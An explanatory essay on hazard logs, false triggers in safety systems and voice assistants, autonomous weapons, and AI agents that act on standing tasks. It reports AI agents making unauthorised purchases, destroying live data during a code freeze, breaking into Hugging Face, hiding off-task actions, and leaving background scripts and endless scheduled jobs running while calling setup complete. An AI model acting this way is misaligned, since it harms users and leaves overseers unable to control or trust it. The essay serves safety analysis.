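The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military programmes keep a hazard log. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident, so an armed system can have an entry before an accident happens.

Each entry names the hazard, its possible causes, the harm it could cause and the hardware or software version it applies to. It also lists the safeguards, how to check them, who has to act and who accepted the remaining risk. One field gives the system's mode, such as storage, maintenance or operation. The archive's entry would need this field because an open lockout valve is normal at night but dangerous during the day.

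Every hazard has two ratings. Severity runs from *catastrophic*, which includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million, through *critical* ($1 million or more) and *marginal* ($100,000 or more) to *negligible*. Probability runs from *frequent*, or likely to occur often in the life of one item, down to *improbable*, which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two into a risk level:

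| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A gas discharge with an archivist in the room could kill, so its severity is catastrophic however rarely it happens. If the engineer thinks it unlikely but possible during the system's life, its probability is remote and the risk is serious. Better safeguards could make it improbable and reduce the risk to medium, but no lower. Another probability level, *eliminated*, is for a hazard that no longer exists, and training or warnings cannot justify using it. To reach that level, the town would have to replace the carbon dioxide with something that cannot suffocate anybody.

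The standard similarly ranks safeguards, with removing the hazard first, then changing the design to reduce the risk, adding protective devices, and adding warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and a programme should avoid relying on them alone for a catastrophic or critical hazard. The archive's lockout valve is a protective device, but shutting it every morning is a procedure. An entry that listed only "lockout valve fitted" would omit that procedure, which is the weaker part of the safeguard.

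Before a programme exposes people to a hazard, an official with the right authority must accept the remaining risk. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree. The log records who accepted the risk, when, and where the signed document is. If the Forrestal had kept a log like this, someone might have noticed the blank space for the captain's acceptance of the pigtail change.

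A team can reasonably close an entry once it has eliminated the hazard, or once tests have confirmed the safeguards and the right official has accepted the remaining risk. Because an accepted hazard is still present, the Department of Defense requires programmes to maintain the log throughout the system's life, and to seek acceptance again if new evidence or a change to the system raises the risk. At Knight Capital, somebody could have logged the unused Power Peg code in 2005, rated it improbable and closed the entry. The programmers who reused its flag in 2012 should then have reopened the entry, but they would have needed to know to check the log.

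Probability ratings are least reliable for software. The standard states that a software function's chance of failure is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data, so it bases the amount of checking on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that acts when nobody can step in needs the most analysis, and software whose commands somebody else must complete needs less. A team that skips the required analysis must record a risk level based on the same two factors, even if nobody has found a fault.

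The current edition of the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) revises the 2012 text. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group has since identified 62 gaps in the 2023 edition and a fuller revision is one option under review.

### Three ways to find hazards for the log

In *failure modes and effects analysis*, an engineer lists the ways each part of a system could fail, what would happen next and how serious that would be. For example, the archive's cylinder valve could stick shut and let a fire burn, or it could leak gas into the pipe. The method works well for faults, but it would probably miss the drill dust because no part is faulty in that case.

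*Sneak circuit analysis* is a search for unwanted paths in a design whose parts all work. The engineer traces where current could flow for each combination of switch positions, including backwards through lamps and relays. Suppose the archive's panel has a lamp-test button that shares a wire with the cylinder valves. Pressing the button while the ventilation is off might send current to the valves and release the gas, even though neither the button nor the wire is faulty. The Deep Space 2 probes had a similar problem when unplanned connections to ground switched them on.

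*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands that a system can give. The analyst asks when it would be dangerous to withhold a command, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late. Asking when it would be dangerous to *give* a command helps identify spurious actuations. For example, it would be dangerous to give the command "release the gas" while somebody is in the room or when the air contains only dust. Either hazard can arise without a fault, and each can be entered in the log.

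The Department of Defense asks for something similar early in a project. Its list of possible sources of accidents includes "inadvertent activation", and for software it tells contractors to consider commands that are accidental, missing or badly timed.

All three methods depend on the analyst's imagination to some extent. The engineers who designed the Soyuz escape system could have identified that firing it while people were on the pad would be dangerous, but they would still have had to realise that the Earth's rotation could trigger it.

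### Valid and invalid actuations at nuclear plants

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires US nuclear plants to report most unplanned actuations of their main safety systems. The NRC's guide to the rule, NUREG-1022, classifies an actuation as *valid* if actual plant conditions met the requirements for starting the system or if someone started it on purpose, and as *invalid* otherwise.

In one of the guide's examples, a technician accidentally caused a short circuit during a calibration, and an essential power supply went dead. An emergency diesel generator started automatically. The actuation was valid because the supply really had lost power, even though the technician's mistake caused the loss.

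The guide also describes maintenance staff who fitted a jumper, a temporary electrical connection, to stop safety systems from starting while they worked. The jumper lost contact, a gas treatment system started and several valves closed. No plant condition required this, so the actuation was invalid. The staff had known it could happen, and the operators had been briefed. The plant still had to report it because the work plan listed the actuation as a possibility, not a definite step.

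An actuation can be valid without being useful. At one reactor that had already shut down, the water level fell and the protection system sent a signal to insert the control rods, which were already in. The NRC counts this as valid because actual plant conditions produced the signal, even if only the control logic responded. By the same reasoning, if the Navy was right about the cause, the sea mines that exploded during the 1972 solar storm had valid actuations because the magnetic field really did change, though these were also spurious because there were no ships.

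The distinction therefore helps identify a remedy. An invalid actuation suggests a problem with the wiring, the sensors or the people working on them. If an actuation is valid but spurious, all of these may be working correctly, and the designer needs to reconsider the trigger condition.

The NRC collects reports of both valid and invalid actuations because safety systems should work when the plant needs them and should not have to operate often or unnecessarily. Plants report most valid actuations by telephone within eight hours and then in writing within 60 days. They can report most invalid ones by telephone alone, within 60 days. The caller says which systems started, whether they started completely and whether they worked, so each false start also serves as an unplanned test.

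Nuclear utilities have wanted to report less. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once relaxed its reporting rules, 17 of the 19 comments came from utilities and industry-supported organisations. As the NRC had expected, they asked it to exempt all invalid actuations of certain safety systems. It chose a narrower change that it expected to cut the industry's reporting work by about 15 per cent.

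Even the present rule leaves out much of what happens before a system starts. If one channel in a two-of-three system gives a false signal, the rule does not require the plant to report it, although one more signal would start the system. The guide also exempts a case in which an operator testing steam valves closed valve D instead of valve C, because the mistake affected only one component.

Another part of the same rule does cover some hazards that have not yet caused harm. A plant must report a condition that could have prevented a safety system from working. For example, if a standby pump seizes during a test because it contains the wrong lubricant, and engineers find the same lubricant in its backup, the plant must report the problem even though the backup has not been needed and so has not failed. This provision covers only possible failures on demand, so a condition that could have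 started a system needlessly, but has not, would have to qualify under another part of the rule.

### A known signal that never reached the requirements

Engineers can also know about a hazard without that knowledge reaching the people who could act on it. Entry 0938 in NASA's *Lessons Learned* database (2001) concerns Mars Polar Lander, whose engines probably stopped early because of a false touchdown signal. The project team knew that the touchdown sensors produced brief false signals when the legs opened, but neither the software requirements nor any of the test plans included a check that the software could withstand these signals.

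NASA concludes that software requirements must reflect how the hardware behaves, including any spurious signals, and that tests must check that they do. The lander's team did not repeat a test after correcting a problem with it, and NASA advises engineers to do so unless they have a clear reason not to.

With a hazard log, the programmers might have learned what they needed to know from the hardware engineers. An entry for false signals at leg deployment would have required a safeguard, such as an instruction to ignore early signals, and a way to check it. The log could still have failed, because a team that trusted the same description of the software as JPL's experts did before the landing would have closed the entry.

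NASA's entry appeared more than a year after the loss, so it can help only later projects whose engineers read it. The Department of Defense tells contractors to review lessons learned, accident reports and hazard logs from similar systems when they compile their first list of hazards.

### What AI incident collections record

Engineers on US military programmes must assess the hazards of AI as part of the ordinary system safety process, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*. The best-known public records of AI failures are collections of events and news.

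The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that labels news about AI as either an *incident*, which has caused harm, or a *hazard*, which could plausibly lead to harm. An instruction that an AI agent has stored but not yet carried out could be a hazard under this definition.

One of the monitor's hazard entries is much more general than that. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces* describes research in which Rubrik, a data security company, warned that businesses were adopting AI agents faster than they were adding controls. According to an AI-generated explanation on the page, this counts as a hazard because the article describes credible risks but no actual harm. The entry's summary does not name an agent, trigger or owner, so nobody could use it to find and disarm an instruction. Other entries may be more specific, but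 a forgotten instruction inside one company would have to reach the news before the monitor could label it.

The AI Incident Database has a similar limit. Its *Incident 1628* (2026) covers a malicious software package that the AI model Claude Mythos 5 reportedly published during a security test. The page links 16 reports, mostly from news organisations. The editors explain that they used 30 July 2026, the day the developer, Anthropic, disclosed the case, as the incident date because Anthropic did not say when it happened. Readers therefore cannot use that date to work out how long the hazard existed before it caused harm. The database accepts cases that nobody has reported elsewhere, called *variants*, but only if they are incidents similar to one it already lists.

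Titles in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* also describe completed events. In one, OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly made an unauthorised transaction of $31.43. In another, a coding agent from Replit reportedly destroyed live data during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The Replit agent had presumably been able to destroy the data for some time, but there was no incident to record until it did.

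METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a more selective collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR scores each case for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and for any steps the agent took to hide this. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

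METR's criteria exclude many spurious actuations even after they have happened. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete some files when a certain email arrives, then forgets the instruction. If a misleading email arrives a year later and the agent deletes the files, it has tried to do what the user asked and has hidden nothing, so it would not have deliberately acted against the user.

In September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Robb thought Muse would ask him before accepting an offer, but later realised that he had set its permission to "Always". Meta said the agent had not breached its privacy controls, and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. The setting had left the agent ready to accept offers without asking Robb,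 and he seems to have noticed this only after it accepted one.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records some details that would be useful in a hazard log, including what an agent could access and whether a safeguard existed and worked. But it too includes only disclosed events.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR urged AI companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead or review these investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. An investigator with broad access might find other actions in the same system that are still waiting for a trigger, but the investigation would begin only after one action had been triggered.

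Public databases would be a poor place to list instructions still waiting for their trigger. A large company might have thousands, most of them harmless, and publishing them would tell an attacker which email to send to trigger one. Whoever runs the agent is therefore in the best position to keep the log.

### A log entry for one standing task

Suppose a design studio stores files for a client called Harrow and has promised to delete them when the contract ends. The studio manager gives an AI agent a *standing task*, an instruction that it keeps and acts on later. When an email arrives saying that the contract has ended, the agent is to delete Harrow's folder. The studio's log entry might look like this:

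| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent deletes Harrow's folder while somebody still needs it |
| Owner | The studio manager, who can cancel the task |
| Armed since | 1 September 2026 |
| Action | Move the folder to a bin that empties after 30 days |
| Trigger | An email that the agent takes as notice that Harrow's contract has ended |
| Incidental events that could meet the trigger | Harrow ends a different contract with the studio; a reply quotes last year's notice; Harrow mentions that its contract with a printer has ended; the mail server delivers an old message again |
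| Inhibits | The sender must be one of two named people at Harrow; the studio's contract register must show "ended"; the manager must approve the deletion |
| Expiry date | 31 January 2027, two months after the contract is due to end |
| Worst outcome | Nobody notices for 30 days, and the studio loses work that would cost $150,000 to redo |
| Risk without inhibits | Marginal and occasional: medium |
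| Risk with inhibits | Marginal and remote: medium |
| Last test | 15 September 2026, with deletion switched off. The agent wrongly accepted two of four misleading emails from a named sender. The register check stopped both |
| Risk accepted by | The studio's director, 16 September 2026 |
| Status | Open. Test again after any change to the agent, the email system or the register |

The test shows how much the studio depends on the register. The sender check would not have stopped either email, because a genuine client can easily send a misleading message. The register check works only if it is independent of the email, which it is here because an accounts clerk updates the register after seeing the signed notice. If the agent updated it from the inbox, one misread email would trigger the deletion and remove the inhibit meant to stop it.

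The inhibits make a false deletion less likely, but the risk level stays at medium because the matrix gives the same result for marginal hazards whether they are occasional or remote. The studio would have to bring the worst loss below $100,000 to get a low rating. It could do this by keeping a backup that the agent cannot delete. But the studio has promised to delete the files, so the backup would need its own expiry date, and Harrow would have to agree to the delay.

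The manager's approval also affects how much checking the agent needs. Under the Department of Defense's scheme, a marginal hazard probably needs only safety-specific testing if a person must complete the command and there are independent safeguards. If the studio dropped the approval and relied on the bin to give people time to step in, it would also have to analyse the software's requirements and architecture.

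The expiry date prevents the task from staying armed for years after everyone has forgotten it. But if Harrow extends its contract until March and nobody renews the task, the email that ends the contract won't trigger it. The studio would then keep files it had promised to delete, which is a failure on demand. Reminding the manager a week before the expiry date would make this less likely.

The entry should stay open as long as the task is armed. To cancel the task, the manager must use the agent's own settings and check that the agent no longer has it. Just marking the entry "closed" would leave the agent ready to delete the folder.

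## AI systems whose trigger is a learned judgement

In the design studio's test, the agent wrongly accepted two of four misleading emails as notice that Harrow's contract had ended. A clock can start an agent without judgement, but here a trained model must read each email and decide whether it counts as that notice. The studio manager did not specify which words to look for.

Such a *learned trigger condition* resembles the archive panel's rule in that the model gives each input x a score s(x), and the system acts if the score reaches a threshold. Even a language model that only answers yes or no gives each answer a probability, which can serve as the score. In the archive, the score is the detector's reading, so an engineer can blow dust, steam and paint fumes at the detector and see how close each brings the reading to 10. The engineer won't think of everything, but knows that the panel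 releases the gas only if that one reading reaches 10.

Emails have no single reading like that. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ sequences of 50 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. The scoring rule consists of millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training, and the only practical way to find an email's score is to run the model on it. If the supplier replaces the model, some emails that used to score just below the threshold may pass it, even though the manager's instruction hasn't changed.

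### How a speaker recognises its wake word

Voice assistants have the longest public record of false firings by a learned trigger. A smart speaker listens all the time for a *wake word*, such as "Alexa", and is supposed to upload sound only after detecting it. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. A small model on the speaker gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.57, the speaker lit up and began to upload. While the speaker was playing music or in a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because the noise made "Alexa" harder to recognise.

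Amazon's servers then checked the same recording with a more powerful model. If that model found no wake word, the servers signalled the speaker to stop, usually within a second or two. This second inhibit isn't independent of the first, because both models receive the same sound. About half of the sounds that falsely activated an Amazon speaker also passed the server check. Microsoft's second check let through only 8 of 197 false activations, although its speaker had produced far more of them than any other in the study.

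Amazon also kept a list of recordings that should not wake the speaker, mostly its own television adverts. The speaker stored 50 of these and received about 40 new ones a week. Because the list contains only known recordings, it cannot stop the speaker from waking to a remark in a household conversation.

### Television as an incidental trigger

Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof room and played them 24-hour samples of television shows, news and speech recordings. They played each sample twice, and light sensors detected when a speaker lit up. The researchers replayed each suspect passage ten times, and two people checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander". The table covers 13 days of English audio.

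| Wake word | False activations | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3 hours |
| Computer | 80 | 4 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 5 hours |
| Echo | 43 | 7 hours |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

Some false triggers are easy to understand afterwards, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Others would be hard to predict. "Utah" set off "Computer", and a car horn in *The Simpsons* set off "Alexa", although six hours of recorded noise caused no false triggers. The researchers also wrote a program that searched a pronouncing dictionary for similar-sounding words, and it found new false triggers for every speaker they tested.

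In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television shows to smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the speakers' lights to detect activations and searched the subtitles for the wake word. The highest rate they report is 0.95 false activations an hour. Most false activations were short, but on some devices one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record part of a private conversation.

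The two studies disagree about Apple's speaker, which was among the best in one and had 51 false activations in the American half of the other. Part of the difference probably comes from how they counted false activations. Dubois and colleagues included responses to "Siri" without "Hey" and activations that happened only once, while Schönherr and colleagues discarded any that failed to recur in ten replays. Most of the false activations that Dubois and colleagues found recurred in fewer than a quarter of their trials, so this choice greatly affects the count. For the same reason, playing a sound once and getting no response is weak evidence that the sound won't activate the speaker.

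These speakers sat beside almost continuous speech, so the rates are probably higher than in most homes, and the 2020 software is now out of date. In a lawsuit over such "false accepts", users accused Google of recording private conversations and using them for advertising. Google denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $68 million, and Apple had already reached a similar $95 million settlement, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The Google settlement was still a proposal when the deadline for claims arrived in August, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here*.

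### Newer measurements

*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a month of recordings from people's homes. Alexa responded when nobody meant it to in 15 of 2,552 exchanges, or about 0.6 per cent. This share of exchanges cannot be compared with an hourly rate. Users visibly reacted to only 40 per cent of these mistakes, which suggests that many would go unreported.

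False activations also occur without a wake word. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. Its microphone opens when the user touches the screen or when the assistant asks a question. Of 3,030 different utterances that the assistant failed to interpret, 71 per cent were unintended, such as background television or a remark to somebody else. The assistant replied to all of them with a general message, so the failures did little harm. An assistant that always chose its best guess would have acted on some of them.

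*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a paper by Samsung researchers, tests a check that runs after the wake word and before the assistant responds. The test used 3,667 recordings from a commercial assistant, 1,309 of them unintentional. That share does not show how often unintentional activations happen in use. A language model estimated whether each activation was a mistake, and the system blocked those above a chosen level of confidence. At 0.85, the check stopped 55 per cent of the unintentional activations but also blocked 21 per cent of genuine requests with noise or other audio problems. At 0.90 it stopped 25 per cent and blocked 11 per cent. At 0.95 it stopped only 3 per cent. A learned trigger therefore still involves the same choice between false firings and missed ones.

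Background sound can cause many more false triggers. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), a model built to detect whether somebody is speaking to the device had a false-trigger rate of 2.1 per cent in ordinary conditions and 7.8 per cent with a television on.

A test can miss whole classes of trigger, as research on voice commands for drones shows. In *Normalise or condition?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained small models to recognise ten spoken commands, such as "up" and "stop", over a drone's rotor noise. The simplest version gave about one false command an hour on rotor noise alone, but 27 an hour on recordings that also contained sounds such as footsteps, alarms and traffic.

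A version trained with added examples of everyday sounds and extra speech gave no false commands in 4.4 hours of rotor noise, but still gave 15 an hour with the other sounds. An engineer who tested it only on rotor noise would have thought the problem was solved. The tests used recordings rather than flights, but on a real drone each false command could have caused an unwanted manoeuvre.

### Moving the boundary without changing the rule

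Dubois and colleagues may have seen a smart speaker's trigger boundary change. In February 2020 they replayed passages that had woken their speakers the previous November. Some that had reliably woken the Echo Dots now woke them in fewer than a quarter of trials. The researchers suspect that Amazon was adapting its detection, perhaps to the voices the speakers had heard. Chance explains some of the fall, because a passage that works half the time will sometimes work twice in a row and seem reliable until it is tested again. But chance should have affected other brands in the same way, and the fall was much larger for the Echo Dots.

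Changing the instructions can also move the boundary. Schneider and colleagues asked language models whether each smartwatch utterance was intended, first with instructions alone and then with some worked examples added. A small Qwen model accepted about 49 per cent of the unintended utterances without examples and about 78 per cent with them, while a small Gemma model's rate fell from about 11 per cent to 8 (rates calculated from the published results). Somebody who adds examples to make an agent more careful could therefore make it less careful, and would have to test the agent to find out.

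Samsung's researchers designed their system to move the boundary. It records when a user cancels or ignores a response and uses this to judge later activations. With this memory, the check at 0.90 stopped 41 per cent of unintentional activations instead of 25 per cent, and blocked fewer genuine requests. Those figures include some recordings that the system had learned from, so they probably overstate its performance. Two phones with the same software and settings would also eventually respond differently, so a test of one would not fully cover the other.

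### How small error rates add up

Developers of wake-word detectors usually set the threshold to allow a set number of false alarms per hour. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) allows 0.5 per hour, and *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares detectors at 0.1. In a home with five hours of speech and television a day, a rate of 0.1 per hour means about 180 false alarms a year. That may be tolerable if a false alarm only lights up the speaker, but not if it unlocks the front door.

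An agent that reads messages has the same problem. Suppose it wrongly judges that the trigger has occurred in 1 message out of 100,000, and reads 200 messages a day. In a year it reads 73,000, so the expected number of false firings is 0.73. If the errors are independent, the formula used earlier for exposure time gives the chance of at least one as

1 − exp(−0.73) ≈ 52 per cent

A model that wrongly fires on one in every 100,000 irrelevant messages is therefore more likely than not to fire falsely within a year. If the genuine message arrives once a year, about 42 per cent of firings will be false. Cutting the yearly chance of a false firing to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in 7 million irrelevant messages.

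It is hard to show that a model is that good. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below even 1 in 100,000, a tester needs to see the model handle about 300,000 messages without a mistake, which is as many as this agent receives in four years. The test messages also have to resemble the ones that will arrive later, and the result may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model.

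Assuming that the agent's errors are independent is also optimistic. If the same misleading sentence appears in every reply of a long email thread, the agent may misjudge them all. A newsletter with a phrase that the model mistakes for the trigger could set off thousands of agents that use that model, much as one solar storm set off many sea mines in 1972.

### Procedures that a keyword or a model activates

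Many agents have a library of written procedures and load one when it seems relevant. A shop's agent, for example, might have a refund procedure that tells it to check the order, pay the customer and close the complaint. The designer can have the agent load this procedure whenever a message contains the word "refund", or describe the procedure in a sentence and let the model decide when to load it.

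| Message | Keyword "refund" | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Please refund my order" | Loads it | Almost certainly loads it |
| "I'd like my money back" | Misses it | Probably loads it |
| "I don't want a refund, just a new lid" | Loads it wrongly | Probably doesn't load it |
| A new question above an old, settled refund request | Loads it wrongly | Could go either way |
| "My last shop always paid me back for this sort of thing" | Doesn't load it | Could go either way |

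The keyword makes cruder mistakes, but the shop can find them in advance by searching last year's messages for "refund", and the same message will give the same result next year. The model makes fewer obvious mistakes, but the rest are harder to predict and can change when somebody edits the description or adds a similar-sounding procedure, such as one for exchanges.

Schneider and colleagues tested a similar choice. They gave models the intended utterances that the smartwatch assistant had failed to interpret, and asked them to pick from 18 described skills or say that none was suitable. The small Gemma and Qwen models were right about 75 and 76 per cent of the time. A much simpler classifier, trained on labelled examples, reached 84 per cent. The models would probably do better on ordinary requests, because this test used only utterances that the assistant had already failed to interpret.

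Giving each model only the five most likely skills worsened the results to 68 and 72 per cent, possibly because the correct skill was sometimes missing from the shortlist. The researchers did not measure this separately. An agent with hundreds of procedures may need a shortlist anyway, because the model cannot read every description each time.

Choosing the wrong procedure can also change which safeguards apply. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes software in which an agent activates procedures through a tool, and some of the agent's prohibitions depend on which procedures are running. With this design, a refund procedure can have its own spending limit, but if the agent handles a refund under the procedure for exchanges, that limit may never apply. A limit that must always hold should therefore not depend on the agent choosing the right procedure.

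The shop could require both the keyword and the model's agreement before it pays anyone. This would stop the request for a new lid from triggering a refund, but it would miss the customer who wants "my money back". An old request at the bottom of a new message might still trigger a refund, because it could mislead both the keyword check and the model. This is probably the right balance for a payment, because a customer who gets no refund will write again. If the procedure only drafts a reply for a person to read, either trigger alone should be enough.

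### Near misses

Researchers sometimes train a language model to behave differently when a particular phrase or date appears, usually to study hidden sabotage. Such work is useful to trigger designers for how the model responds to inputs that resemble the cue but don't match it. Testing only the exact cue and unrelated text could give perfect results without showing how the model handles these near matches.

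The drone detectors are a simple case of behaviour trained to appear on a cue. Lin and colleagues tested them on words outside the list of commands, which set off the various versions about 4 to 7 times in 100. Adding extra words and sounds to the training had mixed effects. In the simplest version, it cut activations from nearby speech from 143 an hour to 66, although some of that speech contained real command words. But single words that were not commands set that version off more often, 6.2 times in 100 instead of 3.8.

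Training on counterexamples therefore doesn't make a model stricter in every case. The studio would need to test its agent on emails that resemble notices but aren't, such as "our contract ends in March" or "we thought about ending our contract", including some it had not used to improve the agent.

### Target profiles in autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software compares what the sensors detect with a *target profile*, which ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* calls "a generalized approximation of a type of target". The profile might be the shape of a military vehicle or the way a person moves. In ICRC's account, the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, and the person who activated the weapon does not know exactly who or what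 it will hit, or when and where.

By this definition a landmine is a very crude example, with weight as its profile, so the idea does not depend on machine learning. ICRC (2016) noted that some missiles and torpedoes already selected their targets after launch, and that missile defences could do so too. It said effective control of such defences seemed to require a single task, targets that were mainly objects, limits on area and time, and a way for people to switch the weapon off. Time limits shorten the exposure time, and area limits reduce the number of things that could match the profile by accident.

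The ICRC wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons, and acknowledges that governments disagree about what existing law requires. Some governments also argue that better recognition could make weapons more discriminating, and a comparison with landmines supports them up to a point. A landmine's pressure plate cannot distinguish a farmer from a soldier, but a weapon that attacks only what it recognises as a tank would not attack the farmer. It would also run out of fuel or battery power, whereas a mine can remain active for thirty years.

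However, the comparison depends on how many people and vehicles each weapon encounters. Suppose five villagers a year step on mines in a field, and every mine explodes. An autonomous weapon covering a busy road might mistake only one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, but if 20,000 civilian vehicles pass in a year, it would attack 20 of them. It would hit more civilians than the mines do, even though it makes far fewer mistakes per encounter. The drone detectors also suggest that an error rate measured on a test range may not hold on a road full of vehicles the model has never seen.

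Even a weapon that recognises its targets accurately could carry out an unlawful attack, because a tank whose crew is trying to surrender still looks like a tank. If the weapon had waited for a decision from the officer who activated it, the officer might have recognised the surrender. Mines are also a low standard for comparison, since most countries have banned those designed to be set off by people. A stronger case for learned recognition would compare the weapon with the soldier or pilot who would otherwise have chosen the target.

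## AI agents that act on schedules and events

An AI agent may not determine its exact action until the trigger arrives, unlike an autonomous weapon, whose software selects the target but whose warhead does the same thing every time. When the design studio's manager tells the agent to delete Harrow's folder once the client's contract ends, the agent stores only that sentence. Months later, a language model has to turn it into a command.

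### From instruction to tool call

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies programs like OpenClaw and describes how they run. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that connects a language model to its owner's files, email and other accounts. In a program like this, the studio's task would go through the following steps.

On 1 September the manager types the instruction, and the software saves it as text, perhaps in a checklist or scheduler. The model does nothing with it until an event starts a run.

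Three kinds of event can start an agent run. A *scheduled job* starts one at a set time, such as seven every morning. A *heartbeat* wakes the model periodically, every 30 minutes by default in OpenClaw, to read its checklist and look for anything that needs attention. An incoming message can start a run if the sender is on the list of people allowed to contact the agent.

On 1 December Harrow writes, "Our contract finished yesterday. Could you send us the final artwork?" The software assembles the model's context from the stored instruction, recent conversation, relevant notes from the agent's long-term memory and descriptions of its tools. A *tool* is a program that the agent can run, for example to list folders, send an email or delete a file. The model reads the context and writes a response. If the response includes a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context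 and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a step limit.

One email can therefore start a chain of actions. The model might list the folders, find both "Harrow" and "Harrow Foods", choose one, and decide whether to send the artwork before deleting anything. There may have been only one Harrow folder in September, so the manager had no reason to specify which one.

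The table compares this task with a fuze and with a relay, which is an electrically operated switch.

| | Relay | Fuze | Standing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the trigger | Enough current in the coil | A physical condition, such as impact | Whatever the model accepts as the event |
| What happens | A contact moves | The detonator fires | The model chooses the tools, targets and wording |
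| What is fixed at arming | Everything except the time | Everything except the time and place | The instruction, the schedule and the permissions |
| What can change during the wait | Wear | Ageing | Files, memory, tools and the model itself |

An engineer can fire a sample of fuzes to learn about the rest of the batch, because each fuze already contains the action it will perform. In October, the studio's manager can check only the instruction and the limits on what the agent may do, because the delete command does not exist yet. The written procedures that agents load, called *skills*, don't fully determine the action either. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls, depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

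Deciding late also has an advantage. A fixed script written in September would fail if somebody moved Harrow's folder in October, and would delete a Harrow project that began in November. A model that checks the folder first might detect either change.

### Many readings of one email

If the studio's task ran on heartbeats, the model would wake 48 times a day, or about 7,300 times before the task expires on 31 January. It might read the same email at every wake-up. Suppose Harrow mentions that its contract with a printer has ended, and the model mistakes this for the notice one time in 20. If each reading were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a day would be

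1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 91 per cent

A model tends to produce the same answer to the same text, so the real figure would be between 5 and 91 per cent.

Rereading helps with genuine notices, because the model can catch at 9:30 a notice it missed at 9:00. The software could instead record which emails the model has already judged. The model would then not have repeated chances to misread the remark about the printer, but it would never catch a notice it missed the first time.

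### Tasks that failed to fire and scripts that never stopped

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents with email, chat and command-line access, each on its own virtual machine. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

Scheduled tasks frequently failed to fire, though Shapira and colleagues give no failure rate. Some agents had no working scheduler for the first few days, and the heartbeats were faulty too. A software update on 10 February fixed part of the problem. People often compensated by hand, for example by sending an agent the message "check email".

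An owner could easily overlook this kind of failure. If nothing needs doing at a heartbeat, OpenClaw hides the model's reply, so a quiet day looks the same to the owner as a day when the heartbeats have stopped. A daily message with the number of wake-ups would show whether the heartbeats were still running, unless the owner learned to ignore it, as Knight Capital's staff ignored their 97 emails.

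The researchers also made four attempts to draw agents into endless activity:

1. They asked an agent to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
2. They asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was watching, so that every check changed the file. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete.
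3. They asked two agents to compare notes. One mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes.
4. They told two agents to answer each other's messages. The conversation went on for at least nine days, and one agent created a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

After the second attempt, a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files. The agent correctly predicted that they would waste resources and that the scripts would be hard to stop, but it left the two existing scripts running.

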